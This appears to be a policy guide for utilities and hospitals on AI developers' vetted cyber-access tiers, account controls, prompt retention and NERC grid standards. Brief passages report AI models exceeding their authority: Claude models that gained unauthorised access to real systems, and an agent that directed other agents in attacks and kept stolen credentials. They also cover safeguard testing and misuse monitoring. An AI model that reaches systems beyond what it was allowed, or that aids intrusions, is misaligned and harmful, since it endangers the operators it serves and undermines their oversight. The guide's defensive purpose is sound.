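In June 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme offered three levels: GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attacks. On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to replace the levels above the ordinary product, so the June terms are out of date.

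Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Red is for penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Under OpenAI's terms at the end of November, Blue loosens the safeguards on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red for looser safeguards. Every organisation approved for Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. A hospital in Blue therefore has to choose between the newest model and looser safeguards. It would not have to make that choice under Anthropic's Defense Access.

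OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the models available at each tier completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided a program that would get past a computer's password store and read protected browser data.

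OpenAI designed this test around the kind of request that Red exists to serve, and it measured whether the model would answer, not whether the answers worked. Still, the gap between Red and Blue is large enough to show what each approval means. Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. This makes Blue useful to a hospital investigating a break-in and nearly useless to someone who writes exploits. The request in OpenAI's example did not say whose computer the program was for. The model would answer it for a Red customer but not a Blue one, based only on what OpenAI had concluded about each organisation beforehand.

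OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how OpenAI reaches that conclusion. For Blue, the owner of a company's workspace applies inside the product. For Red, the owner asks the company's OpenAI account representative. Persona, an identity-checking company, may then email the applicant's contact to verify the business, a step known as Know Your Business. OpenAI also does its own checks of eligibility and suitability, and confirms which tier, models and users it has approved. The looser safeguards are off by default, and the owner turns them on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, staff who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn on a setting before making a request.

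OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned work. It then weighs the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI publishes no list of acceptable certificates, so it can approve a small water utility that has none, but the utility cannot tell in advance whether it will be approved. OpenAI also publishes no target time for a decision, and a large contract does not guarantee access.

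Under OpenAI's November terms, individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a hardware login key. Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. The August announcement described both tiers as available to approved individuals, so OpenAI seems to have tightened access to Red during the autumn.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by early September. OpenAI also promised that water and grid operators would be among the first to get subsidised access. The approved users included defence organisations and law enforcement bodies, whose suppliers Anthropic treats with extra caution. A security firm that works mostly for the military might therefore pass OpenAI's review but fail Anthropic's.

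### Google's Fairwind Program

Google's equivalent is newer and has no published tiers. In July 2026, Google limited its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which offers a successor model and CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes fixes. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) reported more than 650 partners and listed healthcare, telecom, energy and financial networks among the first to get access.

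Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. An approved organisation may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff, and must track how they use it. Customers apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google promises to respond to eligible partners as soon as it can, which makes it hard for a rural hospital to plan. However, any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models.

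### What the checks establish and what they miss

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Business registration and photo ID; credentials for red teams | Business check through Persona where requested, then internal checks | Background check on security history and conduct |
| What they will do | Written description, matched to a tier | Description of planned work, matched to a tier | Use limited to defence and research |
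| Whether they may test the target | In-house and government red teams confirm that each test has prior approval | The customer is responsible for having permission | Attack simulations must be authorised |

All three developers mainly check the applicant's identity. This makes it hard for a criminal to pose as a hospital, and it means the developer can identify and locate an approved customer who misbehaves. For how the customer will use the model, developers rely on the customer's own description. One reason to store the customer's requests is so that the developer can later compare them with that description.

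Developers scrutinize ownership of the tested system least. None of the published procedures requires an applicant to prove that it controls the network or code it intends to examine. Anthropic does require customers that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud to run a command showing that they administer the cloud account. A developer could similarly check control of a public website by asking the owner to post a code there. This method doesn't work for a pump controller on a private network. It also doesn't work for source code, because a thief's copy is identical to the owner's.

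When they apply to Anthropic for access, companies and governments with their own red teams must confirm that someone with authority approves each test. The evidence list for outside testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, even though those firms test other organisations' systems. A firm that tested without approval would still break the rules, because the tier permits only authorised testing.

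Operators also face a problem that software companies rarely do. A utility owns its substation controllers and can authorise a test of them, but the vendor owns the software inside, and the licence may forbid reverse-engineering it. A utility could truthfully state that it has authority over the system and still end up in a dispute with its supplier. The AI developers leave the customer to resolve this.

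### Work for oneself and work for customers

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this limit on the grounds that the greatest risk comes from a person who can prompt the model directly and steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do that.

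Anthropic therefore requires a separate approval for each service or product that an organisation offers its customers. In a managed service, the provider's staff operate Claude and review the results, and the customer gets finished work, such as a report or repaired code. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but cannot direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing products in October. By December it accepted constrained products at the Defense level, but it still did not accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A provider that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

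These rules could surprise some operators. Small towns often share services, and a regional agency might run security for 30 municipal water systems. If the agency scans their networks with its own access, the systems probably count as its customers, even though all are public bodies. The agency should apply for a managed service before it starts.

OpenAI's ordinary approval lets a customer test systems it does not own if it has explicit permission, but does not let it use Daybreak for security services it offers to others. Companies that want to offer such services with Daybreak go through a separate partner programme, whose members include Cloudflare and Cisco, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Google bars its partners from sharing or selling access.

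An operator can also benefit without applying to any of these programmes. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that returns findings and suggested fixes but does not let users prompt Mythos. Anthropic's October programme for suppliers such as Accenture and Rockwell Automation, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, is starting with a small group of providers, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. Most utilities will therefore have to wait for it or use one of the other routes.

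### A worked application

A hypothetical electric utility has 180,000 customers and four security staff, who watch for intrusions, investigate alerts and make sure patches are installed. None of them is a professional penetration tester, so every spring the utility hires a 15-person testing firm to attack its office network and customer website.

The utility should apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, preferably from an Enterprise or Console account, because the cheaper Team plan extends the access to every user, including billing clerks. An administrator signs in with a company email address, shows a photo ID and enters the utility's legal name, address and registration number. The description of the work can be short and concrete: four analysts will examine suspicious files, investigate alerts and confirm suspected flaws in the scripts that carry meter readings into the billing system.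 The administrator attests to the required login controls, which become stricter on 15 December, and accepts the terms. The utility needs no certificate or registry listing. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. After approval, the administrator gives the four analysts their own workspace.

The utility should not apply for Red Team Access because it has no red team to name. Anthropic says that if an organisation relies on outside testers, the testing firm should apply.

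The firm applies for Red Team Access in its own name. Suppose it has a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for a flaw it found in a router. It sends a public link to the entry, makes sure the company name there matches its registration, and attests to a longer list of controls, including background checks. That gives it access for work on its own systems. To use Claude on the utility's network, it must then register its penetration testing as a managed service. It explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and it names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. The two reviews take about three weeks if both are on time, but Red Team reviews are currently running late. A firm with a test booked for April should apply no later than February.

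Before the test, the utility signs a letter listing the systems, dates and methods it permits. Anthropic does not ask the utility for this letter, but the testing firm needs it to show that its work is authorised. The firm's staff run the model, check its findings and give the utility a written report. The utility's analysts never prompt the model.

If the utility also wants its substation controllers tested, the firm may need Specialized Access, which involves a review by the US government and has no deadline. The wait is probably not worthwhile for a single annual test. The firm can test the controllers with conventional tools and use Claude for the office network, where an attacker would probably start.

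With OpenAI, the utility's workspace owner would apply for Daybreak Blue and complete the Persona check if asked. Before using the models for paying clients, the firm would need a place in the partner programme and access to Daybreak Red, which it requests through its account representative. Google's programme would suit the utility only if it already used Google Cloud. The firm could not use its own Fairwind access to serve the utility.

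A firm that fails these reviews can still do the job with older tools, but it may lose the contract to one that passed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) said in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. A utility choosing a security tester has reason to ask which approvals each bidder holds and whether those approvals cover work for clients.

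## What security must an operator have in place to be granted access?

Most of the controls AI developers require protect the login. Someone who stole a grid company's Mythos login would get a model that does work the public version refuses, and the developer would see only requests from a customer it had approved. Reports in April 2026 of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview made this a practical concern.

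Anthropic publishes its requirements by tier. Defense Access, which suits most operators, requires only two of these controls, and both become stricter on 15 December 2026. The table gives the terms Anthropic had published by early December.

| Control | Defense Access until 14 December | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Any type | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
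| API keys (passwords for programs) | Replaced at least every seven days | No static or long-lived keys | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Company-domain accounts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Devices | No condition | No condition | Controlled by the organisation | Also managed, with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background checks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
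| Single sign-on | No | No | No | Yes |

The terms conflict on API keys. Applicants for the two higher tiers attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but the setup instructions for Claude Console call for turning API keys off. Applicants that plan to use Console should prepare to work without them.

### Phishing-resistant authentication

Multi-factor authentication adds a second proof of identity to the password, often a six-digit code from a phone app. It stops an attacker who has only a password from an old data breach, but not one who runs a good phishing site. If an analyst at a utility follows a link to a copy of the Claude login page and types in a password and code, the fake site passes both to the real one within seconds, and the attacker is logged in as the analyst.

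A hardware key prevents this because the analyst never types anything that a fake site can reuse. At registration, the device creates a linked pair of cryptographic keys and gives the public one to the real website. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, which the device signs with the private key. The browser ties that signature to the address of the site that requested it, so a signature made for a lookalike address does not work on the real site. Passkeys use the same method, though many are stored in software and sync between a person's devices through a cloud account.

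OpenAI has required this kind of login for its most capable and permissive cyber models since 1 June 2026. Individual users must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of account protections, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). An organisation can instead attest that its single sign-on includes phishing-resistant authentication.

OpenAI initially accepted software passkeys. Since 1 September, it has required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without one return to the standard models.

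Hardware keys cost tens of dollars each. The utility with four security analysts would spend a few hundred dollars on eight keys, enough to give each analyst a spare. A hospital needs keys only for the staff who use the model, which avoids the difficulty of issuing them to thousands of clinicians who share workstations. Replacing lost keys securely is harder. If the help desk will reset an analyst's login for any caller who sounds convincing, an attacker can get around the key by phoning and posing as the analyst.

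### Short-lived keys and workload identity

Programs cannot tap a hardware key, so a script that sends code to a model every night usually identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters included in each request. Anyone who copies the string can make requests as the customer, and multi-factor login does not prevent this because using the key involves no login. Keys often leak when a programmer shares a script with a key pasted into it.

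With a seven-day limit, a thief who finds a key in last year's backup cannot use it. The limit protects much less against a thief who finds a new key, since a week is plenty of time to search a large codebase. Replacing keys by hand is also tedious, because a utility with five scripts, each with its own key, would make 260 replacements a year.

Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead. The script requests a signed statement identifying it from the platform it runs on, such as a cloud service. Anthropic's system checks the signature and returns a temporary credential, so the script stores no permanent secret that could leak. An intruder who controls the server can still request credentials, but only until the utility shuts them out.

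This is fairly easy to set up for a script that already runs in a large cloud. A script on an old server in a utility's back office has no such platform to confirm its identity, so the utility must either install an identity service or move the script. For a small team, that may take longer than all the other Defense Access requirements combined. A utility that is not ready by 15 December can still have its analysts log in and run the searches themselves.

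Stricter logins can also limit automation. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that customers cannot fully automate the use of API keys in OpenAI's programme. A scan that a utility schedules for 3 a.m. might therefore have to wait until someone is at work.

### Company accounts and single sign-on

A company-domain account uses an email address that the organisation controls. If a tester signs up with a personal address and later leaves, the utility may forget that the account exists, and the tester can still reset its password. With a company address, the utility can close both the mailbox and the account. This costs little, except for small water departments that still use free webmail and would have to buy a domain and move their staff to it.

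With single sign-on, staff log in once to the organisation's identity provider, a service that confirms their identity to other applications, including the AI model. When an employee leaves, an administrator disables one account and the employee loses access to all of these applications. The organisation can also enforce hardware keys in one place instead of separately in every application. However, an attacker who takes over the identity provider gets into every connected application, so its administrators need the strictest login requirements.

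Anthropic requires single sign-on only for Specialized Access. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* reports that OpenAI sets a similar condition for Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive testing, and also requires organisations to enforce multi-factor authentication through their identity provider. Large hospitals and grid companies usually have single sign-on already. Smaller operators may need more expensive plans from several of their software suppliers, because many suppliers charge extra for single sign-on.

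### Devices, networks and people

**Controlled and managed devices.** A hardware key protects the login itself. After that, the browser holds a session token, a small file that keeps the user logged in, and malware on the computer can copy it. An attacker may then be able to use the token without the key. Tokens are often stolen from home computers because family members install games and pirated software on them.

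Red Team Access requires computers that the organisation controls. Specialized Access also requires the organisation to manage them, normally with software that installs updates, enforces disk encryption and can wipe a lost laptop. An operator that already has such a system needs to add a few machines to it. An operator that relies on a consultant with a personal laptop has to supply another laptop and someone to look after it.

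**Outbound network controls** limit where a computer can send data. A testing team might use a separate network that can reach only the AI developer's servers and the system under test. If an analyst accidentally runs a malicious program while studying it, the program cannot contact its owner or send out the team's files.

These controls also restrict the model when it works as an agent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* links to an account of three incidents, reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An agent on a restricted network could reach far fewer systems by mistake. The firewall may cost nothing extra, but someone has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and software updates will fail whenever a supplier changes its servers.

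**Background checks** are meant to catch a false identity or a relevant criminal record before someone joins the team. They offer weak protection against an employee with a clean record who later becomes angry or needs money. A check typically costs far less than a laptop, but it can take weeks, and some countries restrict what an employer may ask about criminal records. Large grid companies already check many of the staff who can reach control systems, so they may need few new checks.

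### A separate workspace

Anthropic and OpenAI both want customers to limit looser safeguards to part of their organisation. In Console, Anthropic does not allow approved access in the default workspace. It advises customers to treat each tier like any other privileged access and to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. Under OpenAI's June 2026 terms, the organisation or workspace with access should be used only for internal security work, not to run applications for customers.

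If a power company ran its billing chatbot in the same workspace as its security team, a stranger could ask the chatbot for an exploit, and the model might comply because it had the security team's permissions. Giving the security team its own workspace prevents this and makes unusual activity easier to spot, since only four known analysts would send requests there. An administrator can usually set up the separate workspace in an afternoon.

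### Attestation and audit

An operator that applies for Defense Access attests that it has the two required controls, while a Red Team applicant attests to six controls. Anthropic's published procedure does not include a visit or inspection to verify these statements.

Console checks some of these requirements automatically. It shows an administrator which ones a workspace has not met and keeps the workspace inactive until it meets them. It can check API keys because Anthropic issues them and knows when they expire. For background checks or a firewall inside a utility's building, Anthropic has to rely on the applicant to be honest and to know its own network.

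An auditor would ask for evidence. For the controls in the table, that might mean:

- comparing the list of people in the workspace with the dates of their background checks
- looking for exceptions in the login policy, such as an executive who still uses text-message codes
- comparing the dates on which employees left with the dates on which their accounts closed
- trying to reach a forbidden address from the testing network
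- checking key replacements over several months, because a control that worked in June may have lapsed by September

Honest organisations can fail tests like these. For example, an IT manager may state that every login is phishing-resistant, not knowing that a contractor was exempted two years ago.

Red Team applicants can submit an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report. Both come from outside auditors but cover only the parts of the business the company chose to include. A utility could have a certificate for its data centre while its testers work from an office that no auditor has visited.

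Attestation is probably the right choice for Defense Access. An audit can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, which would exclude the small operators that most need help, and the tier does not permit the most dangerous work. Attestation is harder to defend for the top tier, whose members rehearse attacks on power grids, although the US government's part in that tier's reviews may add some scrutiny. Developers could also verify more without an audit. For example, OpenAI could check part of what organisations now attest, because common single sign-on standards let an identity provider report how a person logged in.

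### Why developers want to keep prompts

Data retention is the condition most likely to trouble an operator's lawyers. Anthropic requires it of everyone in the Cyber Verification Program unless they have an exemption. Separately, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, including the publicly available Fable models, for 30 days. This rule took effect on 9 June 2026.

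Some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, or divide an intrusion into small tasks that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that examined each request and then discarded it could easily miss the connection between requests.

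Retention can also protect the operator. If a thief starts using a water company's login at night to study other companies' systems, the change can be detected only by comparison with a record of the company's normal use. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

But the stored prompts may include an operator's source code and proof that a particular flaw can be exploited. Retaining them therefore puts another copy of the operator's most sensitive material somewhere the operator does not control.

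By default, Anthropic staff cannot read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged conversations and data the law requires it to keep. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

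That exception matters more for security teams than for most customers, because automated systems scan for signs of hacking and a legitimate exploit test resembles hacking. The conversations a utility would least want Anthropic to keep could therefore be among the most likely to be kept for two years.

### Zero retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the developer processes a request, returns the answer and stores neither. This is normally unavailable for covered models, Anthropic's term for those under the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers a temporary exemption, which Anthropic may change or withdraw, for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in their own internal business applications. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can also use every model in the verification programme without retention, but only for internal work, so a testing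 firm's exemption may not cover its work for a utility.

Customers with an ordinary zero-retention agreement can still use some features that store data. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until somebody deletes them or they expire, and it may keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. An engineer could therefore upload the software from a pump controller and wrongly believe that nothing remains on Anthropic's servers.

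Hospitals have a separate contract for patient data, called a business associate agreement. The agreement permits storage with added protections, and Anthropic says a hospital using it does not also need zero retention. It excludes Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so an analyst who used Claude Code to examine files from an infected nursing station might expose patient records outside the agreement.

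OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need approval for zero retention. Under its June terms, acceptance into its trusted access programme does not include that approval. OpenAI may also make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice.

### Storage that the customer controls

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026 as a way to monitor for misuse without holding customers' data. Prompts and outputs go to the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a moving window of that data for patterns across sessions. When they find one, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that it contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case and investigates, and no Anthropic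 employee reviews the conversation.

The system reached public beta in November. It works with Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft's. The verification programme's terms still give members access only once it is generally available. A utility that applies in December should therefore either expect Anthropic to hold its data for 30 days or request an exemption before sending any code.

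Anthropic charges nothing for the service, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers. Staff time will often cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review alerts. A bank already has analysts watching alerts around the clock, but a hospital with two security staff may not see a weekend alert until Monday.

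A small team also has a conflict of interest. If one of the utility's four analysts misuses the model, the alert may go to that same analyst. The utility should also send alerts to someone outside the team, such as its compliance officer.

OpenAI previewed a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy at the time, and the two companies' approaches have since become more alike. They still differ in who learns of a problem. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer, though its staff cannot see the content. The customer can share the conversation to appeal. This gives OpenAI a better chance of stopping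 a dishonest customer, but an operator could lose access over an alert that OpenAI's staff cannot check.

### Protecting the findings

A successful search leaves the operator with a list of unpatched flaws to keep secret, often with proof that each can be exploited. Anthropic's required controls include no specific rules for storing this list.

The operator's own copies are probably a bigger risk than the developer's. Anthropic normally deletes its copy after 30 days, while a flaw in a substation controller may stay unfixed for much longer. Meanwhile, details of the flaw can spread to an analyst's laptop, the repair ticket, an email to the vendor and the nightly backup. A transcript may also remain in Anthropic's Compliance API, which organisations use to review their staff's activity. It keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions for six years unless the organisation sets a shorter period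 or has zero retention.

A sensible arrangement is to keep the full findings in one encrypted store, on a separate network from the affected equipment, and to log who opens each file. Most people involved in a repair do not need the full findings. The engineer responsible for a controller needs to know which function is faulty, and the vendor needs the proof to reproduce the fault. The crew sent to the substation only needs to know which update to install.

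Once the operator has confirmed the fix at every site, it can delete the working exploit and keep a short record of what it repaired and when. It should also delete copies in tickets and chat histories, and set backups to expire. Publicly owned utilities may also have to release records that residents request. Many US states exempt security information about infrastructure, but staff may have to label a document correctly for the exemption to apply.

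### What the developers leave out

CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals are a voluntary set of basic protections for critical infrastructure, first published in 2022 and revised since. The comparison below is between the 2023 edition and the controls that Anthropic's applicants attest to.

| Protection | CISA goals | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Yes, where available | Yes, in every tier from 15 December |
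| Short-lived credentials for programs | Not specifically | Yes |
| Background checks | No | Higher tiers |
| Separation of office and plant networks | Yes | No |
| Tested backups | Yes | No |
| Plan for responding to an attack | Yes | No |
| Repair of flaws that attackers already use | Yes | No |

The lists differ because Anthropic's controls are mainly meant to keep a powerful model from people who shouldn't have it, while CISA's goals are meant to keep services such as water running. A utility could meet every condition for Specialized Access and still have a direct connection from its billing office to its pump controllers. A red team's ISO certificate or SOC 2 report may cover its backups and response plans, but Defense Access applicants don't need either document.

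Network segmentation, the division of a network into parts with controlled connections between them, limits what an intruder can reach. CISA's goals call for an operator to block all traffic between its office and plant networks except what it has specifically allowed. Backups matter because an attacker may erase the controllers' settings. The goals call for testing backups at least once a year, since an untested backup may be unusable.

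Developers have a reasonable argument for leaving these out. An AI company is poorly placed to judge a water plant's network, and every added condition would exclude more small operators. Capacity to patch is different because it determines whether searching for flaws does any good. A developer could ask an applicant who will repair the flaws it finds, how many repairs it completed last year and what it does when a repair has to wait. CISA's goals allow an operator to isolate or monitor equipment when patching would endanger safety or interrupt service, and an applicant could describe in a paragraph how it would do that.

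## What do electricity security standards require when a utility uses AI?

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of NERC, the grid reliability body, require power companies on the North American grid to keep control systems behind a defended network boundary and plan for attacks, among other things. AI developers leave these requirements out of their own conditions. The standards also govern who may see a substation's network diagram and what a utility must check before it changes the software on a controller, although NERC did not write them with AI in mind. An engineer who pastes such a diagram into a chatbot can therefore put the utility in violation.

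### How the standards bind a utility

Teams of industry experts draft standards for NERC, a nonprofit, and the industry votes on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate electricity, then either approves a standard, which makes it mandatory, or sends it back. In a February notice, FERC (2026) noted that the standards do not prescribe particular technologies, which is why they can cover AI tools that did not exist when the standards were written.

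Six regional bodies do most of the auditing. NERC proposes penalties and FERC reviews them, as FERC staff explained at a conference of the Midwest's regional body, MRO (2026). The maximum penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day, and in 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million over 127 violations. FERC also audits a few utilities itself. Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* describes how FERC staff request data, visit sites, interview employees and watch equipment in operation. The audits are confidential, but FERC publishes anonymized lessons from them.

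A utility's duties depend on how much harm its computers could cause. Under CIP-002-5.1a, the utility lists and rates its BES Cyber Systems, the computers whose failure or misuse could disturb the bulk electric system (BES) within 15 minutes.

| Impact rating | Typical examples | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that run the grid across a large region | Nearly every requirement |
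| Medium | A 1,500-megawatt power plant, a 500-kilovolt substation, a smaller control centre | Most requirements, with fewer where the system has no outside network connection |
| Low | The rest of the bulk system, such as a small city's 138-kilovolt substation | Mainly one standard, CIP-003 |

FERC has noted that most systems fall in the low category and so face fewer requirements.

The 15-minute test also helps to classify AI tools. It doesn't cover a demand forecast that a planner reads the day before, but it probably covers software that uses the same forecast to adjust generators minute by minute.

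Much of the equipment that customers see is exempt from the standards. Federal law excludes local distribution, and the bulk system generally begins at 100 kilovolts, well above the voltage of the lines along a residential street. A utility with 180,000 customers might own hundreds of miles of exempt lines and only a few substations that the standards cover.

State regulators can regulate the exempt part. New York has ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by 16 November 2026 and to disclose how they govern it, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the regulators were worried about a growing dependency on AI. The inventory gives regulators information they need to set rules for these tools, but it does not protect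 utilities by itself.

### What an AI tool has to satisfy

FERC approved two sets of new versions of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in March 2026. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) covers 11 standards and makes it easier for utilities to run several virtual computers on one physical machine. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) covers low-impact sites. Utilities have a transition period before they must comply with the new versions, and FERC staff were still citing the older CIP-004-7 in October.

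| Subject | In force, December 2026 | Approved successor | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | CIP-004-7 | CIP-004-8 | Background checks, training, approval and removal of access |
| Network perimeter | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 | A controlled boundary and secure remote access |
| System security | CIP-007-6 | CIP-007-7 | Patches, malware protection, logs and logins |
| Changes | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | Approval and checking of changes against a recorded baseline |
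| Information | CIP-011-3 | CIP-011-4 | Identification and protection of BES Cyber System Information (BCSI) |
| Suppliers | CIP-013-2 | CIP-013-3 | Assessment of supplier risk before buying |
| Low-impact sites | CIP-003-9 | CIP-003-11 | A basic security plan |

Under CIP-004, anyone who can log in to a high-impact system, or to a medium-impact one with an outside network connection, needs a background check every seven years and training every 15 months. If the utility dismisses that person, it must cut off their remote access within 24 hours. Someone who can only read documents about the system needs the utility's approval but no background check.

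CIP-011 requires the utility to identify BCSI, the information about grid control systems that could help an attacker, and to protect it wherever it goes. Until 2024, this was very hard to do with cloud services, because the old version of CIP-004 required utilities to control who could reach the places where they stored BCSI, and a cloud provider may spread one file over many servers. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* explains that three parts of the standard had unintentionally blocked cloud storage and that CIP-004-7 replaced them on 1 January 2024. Under the new version, a person has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it. A technician at the cloud company who can copy an encrypted file but has no key therefore does not have access.

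The network and system security standards, CIP-005 and CIP-007, apply to a model that runs inside the control centre but not to an office chatbot that reads manuals. CIP-005 requires the model's traffic to pass through a controlled gateway that blocks everything the utility has not specifically allowed. The utility must record a reason for each exception, including any connection that sends questions to a cloud model. CIP-007 requires the utility to look for new patches at least every 35 days, close network ports it does not need and keep security logs for 90 days.

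A utility can do this for a server in its own building, but not easily for a developer's data centre, where it never sees the machines and the next request may run on a different one. According to Energy Central, the people who drafted these requirements never considered systems outside the utility's premises. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) describes an earlier round of audits in which FERC staff urged utilities to examine their outside providers more carefully. So a utility can lawfully send BCSI to a cloud model, but it would struggle to show compliance if that model became part of a high- or medium-impact control system.

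CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for assessing suppliers of high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover topics such as whether the supplier will report break-ins and disclose known vulnerabilities. The utility must follow its plan, but it does not violate the standard if the supplier refuses those terms. This exception is relevant to AI purchases because AI developers offer most customers a standard contract. A chatbot subscription for the engineering office probably falls outside CIP-013, even if staff enter sensitive information about grid control systems (BCSI), because the utility is not buying a control system.

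In an executive order on 26 August 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. The order applies at 69 kilovolts and above and also covers software and suppliers' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. A utility should get legal advice before building a Chinese open-weight model into grid software.

**Low-impact sites.** CIP-003-9, which added controls on suppliers' remote access, took effect this year, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. CIP-003-11 also requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP–003–11* (2026) addresses the risk that an attacker could hit many small sites at once. NERC's plan gives utilities about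 three years to comply.

Neither version extends the BCSI rules to low-impact sites. NERC's standards therefore allow an engineer to upload the network diagram of a low-impact substation to a free chatbot. This gap is large because many small substations share the same equipment.

### What FERC staff found in 2026

On 13 October, FERC staff published three lessons from their 2026 audits, one of which concerned AI. The auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Utilities generally controlled the tools but varied in how they handled the tools' access. FERC staff linked the finding to three requirements of CIP-004-7, which cover approving and reviewing access to systems (R4), removing that access (R5), and access to BES Cyber System Information (R6).

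The staff called these products "super intelligence" tools. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, the staff's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

An AI office assistant such as Copilot can expose sensitive files without anyone breaking in, because it can search the files its user has permission to open. Suppose the whole engineering department was mistakenly given access to a folder of substation drawings five years ago. Few people would have found the folder by browsing, but the assistant may quote from it the first time a junior engineer asks how the substation connects to the control centre. The assistant makes the old permission mistake much easier to exploit.

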